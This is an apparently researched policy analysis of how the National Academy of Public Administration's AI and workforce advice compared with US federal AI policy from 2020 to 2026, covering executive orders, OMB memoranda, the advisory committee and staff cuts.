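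Executive Order 13960 required more action on the AI workforce than the staff acknowledged. They wrote that it mentioned an AI-ready workforce but "does not order specific action". The order required agencies to provide "appropriate training to all agency personnel responsible for" designing, developing, buying and using AI. It also told GSA to create an AI track in a fellowship program that brings in outside experts, and OPM to report on how job rotations could spread AI expertise.

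### Testing for influence with the advisory committee

A match shows only that a policy resembles a recommendation. Advice can have influenced a policy only if it came before the officials who wrote the policy settled on the idea. The policy should also contain something distinctive that they were unlikely to have taken from elsewhere. The best evidence would be a citation, a record of a meeting or an account from someone who helped write the policy. A missing citation does not rule out influence, since officials often use advice without crediting it.

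Proposals for a federal AI advisory committee predate the Academy's 2020 advice, so the idea did not originate there. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017) announced legislation for one on December 12, 2017. The bill, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), would have directed the Secretary of Commerce to set up the committee. Senators Heinrich, Portman and Schatz introduced *S. 1558* (2019) on May 21, 2019. According to Bill Sponsor's summary, *Senate Bill 1558*, that bill already used the name National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

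The law's direct predecessor was the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which Eddie Bernice Johnson and five colleagues from both parties introduced on March 12, 2020. Section 104 of the bill already required the committee, five months before the Academy published its AI paper. House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) listed endorsements from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the Allen Institute for AI and Amazon Web Services, among others.

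Between the March bill and the final law, Congress moved responsibility for the committee from the Secretary of Energy to the Secretary of Commerce, expanded its list of duties from nine to thirteen and added the law enforcement subcommittee. The AI group could have influenced the additions, particularly the one on facial recognition. But the group had asked for a moratorium, which others had already proposed, and had not mentioned a subcommittee. The section of the law that creates the committee does not cite the Academy, though it tells the Secretary to consider suggestions for members from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which are separate organizations.

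The committee, which mainly writes recommendations of its own, is also an imperfect match for the single federal entity that the AI group wanted. The National AI Initiative Office, which the White House opened in January 2021, comes closer, because the law makes it a point of contact for agencies, industry and state governments. The March bill had also included that office, the workforce study and the support for interdisciplinary research. In January 2025 the committee drafted advice for the new administration, *Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump* (NAIAC, 2025), which included AI in government among its ten priorities.

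The paper is more likely to have influenced Executive Order 13960, because the order came after it. But the order refers to the Defense Department's AI principles, which the AI group had also used as its model, and to similar principles that the intelligence agencies adopted in July 2020. The order and the Academy's paper could therefore resemble each other because they had a common source. Shark did not mention the order in his December 2020 article for Nextgov. He would have had good reason to if he thought his group had helped shape it, although he may have written the article before the order came out.

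Other organizations gave similar advice. Malague and Chenok, writing for the Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center, told the next administration to build on existing federal AI programs. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions, covered bias, transparency, privacy and oversight in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

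### What Fellows still wanted in November 2021

In November 2021 the National Academy of Public Administration asked Fellows what leaders should do over the next few years to make AI more trustworthy and encourage innovation. Lee Feldman, a former city manager, suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consider uniform standards for vendors that supply AI to local governments. Hendler wanted officials, before deploying a system, to know how it could fail safely and how it would change existing work. He recommended that universities and other organizations with nothing to sell provide training, whereas Shark had lost confidence in universities. Shark's first priority was to teach government workers to think critically, and he argued that agencies should not leave AI to their technology departments.

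M-24-10 later addressed part of Shark's concern by requiring large agencies to set up AI governance boards with senior officials from outside technology, including those responsible for budgets, legal advice and civil rights. In January 2023 NIST published a framework for managing AI risks, as the National AI Initiative Act had required. The framework is voluntary. A city could ask its vendors to follow it, but the federal government did not require them to.

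## The 2024 election advice and federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the Academy wrote mainly for voters. Its project, "Election 2024: What Does Good Government Look Like?", opened on September 9, eight weeks before the election. The National Academy of Public Administration (2024) promised new videos, podcasts, studies and personal stories every week until the vote. Terry Gerton, the Academy's president, wanted voters to "connect to the real people who make government at every level work". In its 2020 papers the Academy had advised an administration on AI, data and hiring, but most of the 2024 material made the case for career civil servants to a public that had lost trust in government.

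### What the Academy published

On its project page, the National Academy of Public Administration (2024) offered one-page sheets from eight groups of Fellows, including the Standing Panel on Technology Leadership. In 2020, the Academy had devoted a separate paper to AI.

The panel did more on AI outside the election project. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, it published *A Call to Action* (2023), asking for new ways to educate officials and the public about the technology. That autumn it made an eight-part online series with the publisher GovExec on subjects including AI in decision-making, the displacement of workers, and chatbots in public comments on regulations. In July 2024 it held a session on who should lead AI governance. Theresa Pardo moderated and Doug Robinson spoke, according to the Academy's annual report. Both had helped write the AI agenda paper, so the Academy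 still had people who could have updated it.

The closest thing to a transition memo was a newspaper-length article, *How the next administration can make government more effective, restore trust*, which Gerton wrote for Federal News Network with Srikant Sastry, a managing partner at the advisory firm Cherry Bekaert. The article resulted from a discussion Gerton led among senior officials in Denver in July 2024, at the annual conference of AGA, an association for government financial managers. The Standing Panel on Executive Organization and Management, which had spent the year working on trust in government with Cherry Bekaert's sponsorship, used the meeting to test priorities for the next President's Management Agenda.

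The article had five themes: trust, technology, the workforce, data, and cooperation between levels of government. Gerton and Sastry wanted steady investment in technology, including AI and automation, and wanted agencies to stop spending on old systems once they had replaced them. They also wanted agencies to be free to experiment, provided that they protected privacy and security. They asked the next president to spend "significant time and political capital on targeted civil service reforms" and to "fend off damaging proposals", which they did not name. The best known at the time was Schedule F, a plan from Trump's first term to make it easier to dismiss officials who work on policy.

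The article also called for agencies to use data in every decision, and for federal officials to build on the partnerships with states, cities and tribes that had formed during the pandemic. These are reasonable aims, but no theme came with a deadline, a sum of money or a responsible official. The article opened with the question of which parts of President Biden's management agenda should stay and which should change, but did not go through them. It gave a transition team little to act on compared with the 2020 proposal for a new information official at OMB.

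The project included memos to the next president, written by students. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Pioneering Solutions* invited graduate students to recommend one presidential action on a Grand Challenge in no more than 1,500 words, and barred text written with AI. A group of Fellows picked the winners. Hyun Kwan Jung, a master's student at Arizona State University, won one category with a memo called "Make Government AI Ready". The prize reflects the judges' opinion and does not make the memo the Academy's advice. Under the rules, winners would receive a certificate, a recorded interview and a place on the Academy's website. The rules did not provide for delivering the memos to anyone in government, although another winner, Megan Di Giovanni, told UMass Amherst (2024) that she hoped the next administration would receive them.

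### A transition with little room for outside advice

Even a detailed paper would have had trouble finding readers. Monti, Blachman and Haddad (2025) reviewed the handover for the Partnership for Public Service in *The 2024-25 Presidential Transition*, drawing on participants from the Trump and Harris teams, Biden's staff and career officials. They described the Trump transition as a small, closed group that worked mostly from Florida and chose people partly for loyalty. It did not sign its agreement with the White House until November 26, and its review teams, the usual readers of transition papers, reached agencies only in mid-December, about six weeks late.

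Trump's team took its plans from allied organizations instead. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), staffed by veterans of his first term, wrote action plans and passed them to the transition, often to the same people who had drafted them. By May 2025 at least 73 former AFPI staff were serving in the administration. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for Renewing America also supplied policies and people, although Trump had disavowed all such plans during the campaign. Monti and colleagues linked this preparation to the record pace of Trump's early executive orders.

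The Partnership advises transition teams, so it has an interest in the customary process. Still, it reported specific dates and appointments, which suggest that in 2024 an organization needed its own people on the team to be heard. Harris's smaller team might have been easier to reach. She had been reading memos on policy and decision-making since September, and her review teams were ready to start by Election Day.

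### The Academy after the inauguration

James-Christian Blockwood had succeeded Gerton by Inauguration Day. In the National Academy of Public Administration's *Statement from President & CEO James-Christian B. Blockwood* (2025), he offered to work with the new administration and said government must "modernize personnel management and technology systems" and focus on results that data could show, but he did not mention AI.

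By spring the Academy was writing for officials who had to carry out the new president's orders. *Announcing the Academy White Paper Series* (Isman, 2025) introduced short papers for agency leaders dealing with staff cuts, reorganizations and smaller budgets. The first, five pages long, advised political appointees and career staff on how to work together. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Academy Analyses* also lists papers on personnel offices, the return to full-time office work, performance with fewer resources, and the history of government reform. None of these papers is about AI, though Isman named technology as something leaders should consider when they move an office or function.

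The National Academy of Public Administration took an accommodating tone. Its *Optimizing Performance* presented the layoffs as a continuation of earlier presidents' efforts, including President Clinton's elimination of 250,000 jobs. In the summer, its *How to move forward if the dust doesn't settle* praised a memo on "right-sizing" by Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, and expressed hope that the administration would turn from disruption to "effective execution". The Academy had a reason to be polite because it depends on federal contracts, but the papers also met a practical need, since agency managers had to carry out the cuts whatever they thought of them.

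The Academy returned to AI in *Reimagining Government Part 4 Transforming Capacity*, an article that looked ahead to the country's 250th anniversary in 2026. The article argued that AI is a responsibility for every executive, not just technology chiefs, and belongs in the training of public servants at all levels. It also imagined environmental rules that tighten when pollution rises, with AI working out the changes and people approving them. It proposed research, surveys and designs for pilot projects as next steps. Its vision for AI was more ambitious than the 2020 paper's, but it made no specific recommendations to the president, Congress or OMB.

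### New rules for agencies' AI

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explained that the revocation did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order, so the Biden administration's OMB memoranda stayed in force for the time being. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It gave OMB 60 days to revise the memoranda and White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

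OMB issued the replacements on April 3. The White House (2025) presented them as a break with the past, and Lynne Parker of its science and technology office said they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". In M-25-21, OMB formally rescinded M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, but MeriTalk reported that the new guidance closely followed the old. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Reis of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also found "more overlap than I expected".

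M-25-21 kept chief AI officers, agency governance boards and yearly AI inventories. Biden had created the chief AI officers' role by executive order, so Trump's OMB could have dropped it. The inventories had firmer support because Trump himself had started them with Executive Order 13960 and Congress had written them into law in 2022. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* used inventories for 2023 through 2025, which covered both administrations.

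OMB also kept minimum practices for risky systems but merged the separate rights and safety categories into one, called high-impact AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using such systems. They still had to test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They no longer had to follow the specific instructions in M-24-10 to look for and reduce discrimination. They also no longer had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, which makes the right of appeal less useful to people who don't know AI was involved.

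Memorandum M-25-22 replaced the 2024 guidance on buying AI. It kept the warning against depending on one vendor and told agencies to favor American products. The number of rules fell less than the talk of bureaucracy implied. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements from laws, executive orders and OMB guidance, including the law requiring GSA to run its AI Center of Excellence.

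The action plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on July 23, 2025, after the White House had received more than 10,000 public comments. It recommended that agencies give every employee who could benefit from advanced language models access to them and training in their use. It also proposed a formal council of chief AI officers, a program to lend AI specialists between agencies, and a shared system for buying AI through GSA. These proposals resemble the Academy's longstanding advice on skills and sharing, but with so many comments, many other people must have suggested them too.

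On the same day, Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". It requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04, gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to put these principles into their contract policies and let users report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The meaning of "bias" in federal policy had changed since 2020, when the AI group worried mainly that systems would treat people unfairly because of race. M-26-04 is about political slant in what a system writes.

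### Staff cuts and the new management agenda

The administration departed much further from the Academy's advice on the workforce. On his first day Trump froze hiring, ended federal diversity programs and revived Schedule F under a new name. He also turned the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his cost-cutting project. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, its in-house group of software developers and designers. Kupor said that about 317,000 employees would leave the government in 2025 and 68,000 would join.

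The Academy's Fellows had argued for nearly the opposite. In 2024 the Standing Panel on the Public Service published articles defending the merit system and opposing the spread of "at-will" employment, under which managers can dismiss people without giving a reason. The election page also included a paper on the business case for diversity in the public sector.

Within a year the government was recruiting technologists again. In December 2025 OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two-year terms. This fit the general wish to recruit technical talent, but short terms do little for retention, and the agencies had just lost experienced people who knew their systems. In June 2026 personnel chiefs were also concerned about the employees who remained and emphasized better skills for mid-career staff, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Agencies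 look to AI to improve hiring and build workforce skills*.

OMB published the new President's Management Agenda in December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demystifying the New President’s Management Agenda* treated its release as one of the OMB rituals that continue whoever is president. The content was less routine, with three headings on shrinking the government and eliminating waste, ensuring accountability, and delivering results while buying American. The agenda included digital services and easier data sharing, both of which Gerton and Sastry would have recognized. But they had hoped the agenda would restore trust by showing what government programs achieve, and this one began with making the government smaller.

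### From management to security in 2026

M-25-21 still influenced agencies' decisions in the summer of 2026. In August, OPM advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not in the category that requires extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under M-24-10, OMB had presumed that AI used to screen applicants affected people's rights. A category that covers decisions with significant effects can therefore become quite narrow in practice if officials treat the software as support for a human decision.

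AI purchasing remained a weak point. GAO recommended that four large buyers, including the Defense Department and GSA, systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases for other agencies to use, and all four agreed.

Much of the new policy that year concerned advanced models and national security. In June Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that he also told them to protect the most advanced models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. By August the government had a voluntary program for testing companies' models, with a large role for the National Security Agency. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not identify the companies taking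 part.

In October the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He also leads a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, the task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early 2027. The Academy's election material focused on how agencies use AI and did not cover testing the most powerful commercial models. The government now also had to decide how to deal with the companies that make AI.

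### The 2024 advice beside the advisory committee's

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) had also drafted advice for the new administration, and it had a formal channel for delivering it that the Academy lacked. *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (Nextgov/FCW, March 2025) reported that the final version would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, and eventually to the White House.

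Its members openly adapted their advice to Trump. They wrote that they had developed the recommendations "to align with the administration's stated AI priorities", and they cited his orders from 2019 and 2020 in their footnotes. They even credited him with signing the law that created the committee, although Congress had passed it over his veto. Where later policy matches their advice, Trump may have been continuing what he had already begun.

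The table compares the article by Gerton and Sastry with the committee's draft and with later federal policy.

| Gerton and Sastry, 2024 | NAIAC, January 2025 | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Invest steadily in technology, including AI | Plan AI research funding across agencies | Partial match: a strong push to adopt AI, without a commitment to steady funding |
| Let agencies experiment, with privacy and security protected | Create a shared framework for testing AI models | Partial match: M-25-21 encourages use and requires tests for high-impact AI |
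| Improve recruitment and retention | Fully staff AI leadership posts | Mixed: chief AI officers kept and Tech Force created, but large staff cuts |
| Resist drastic changes to the civil service | No similar advice in its summary | Reversed: Schedule F revived |
| Make data easier to use in decisions | Use linked health records for research on care | Partial match: a March 2025 order on sharing data between agencies |
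| Strengthen partnerships with states and localities | Hold a summit with states and localities on AI | Largely reversed on AI regulation |

The March 2025 order told agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data and sought federal access to data from state programs that receive federal money. Gerton and Sastry had wanted data to be "more accessible and actionable", but they had also called for privacy protection and cooperation with states, and demanding states' records makes both harder. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which is nearly the opposite of the joint federal, state and local strategy the 2020 group had proposed.

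Nearly everyone who gave advice called for skilled staff and wider adoption of AI. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, held a roundtable around the time of the transition. Participants stressed training for government workers and predicted that efforts to advance AI in government would persist under Trump, "even if described differently". M-25-21 broadly fits that prediction. In January 2026 the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* asked Congress to require agencies to plan for their AI workforce. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* put hiring AI experts and speeding up adoption among its top priorities.

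NAIAC wanted Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute, a federal center for testing advanced models, and give it more money. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Although the America First Policy Institute had little sympathy for the Biden officials who founded the center, it too later complained that the center still lacked a basis in statute and adequate funding.
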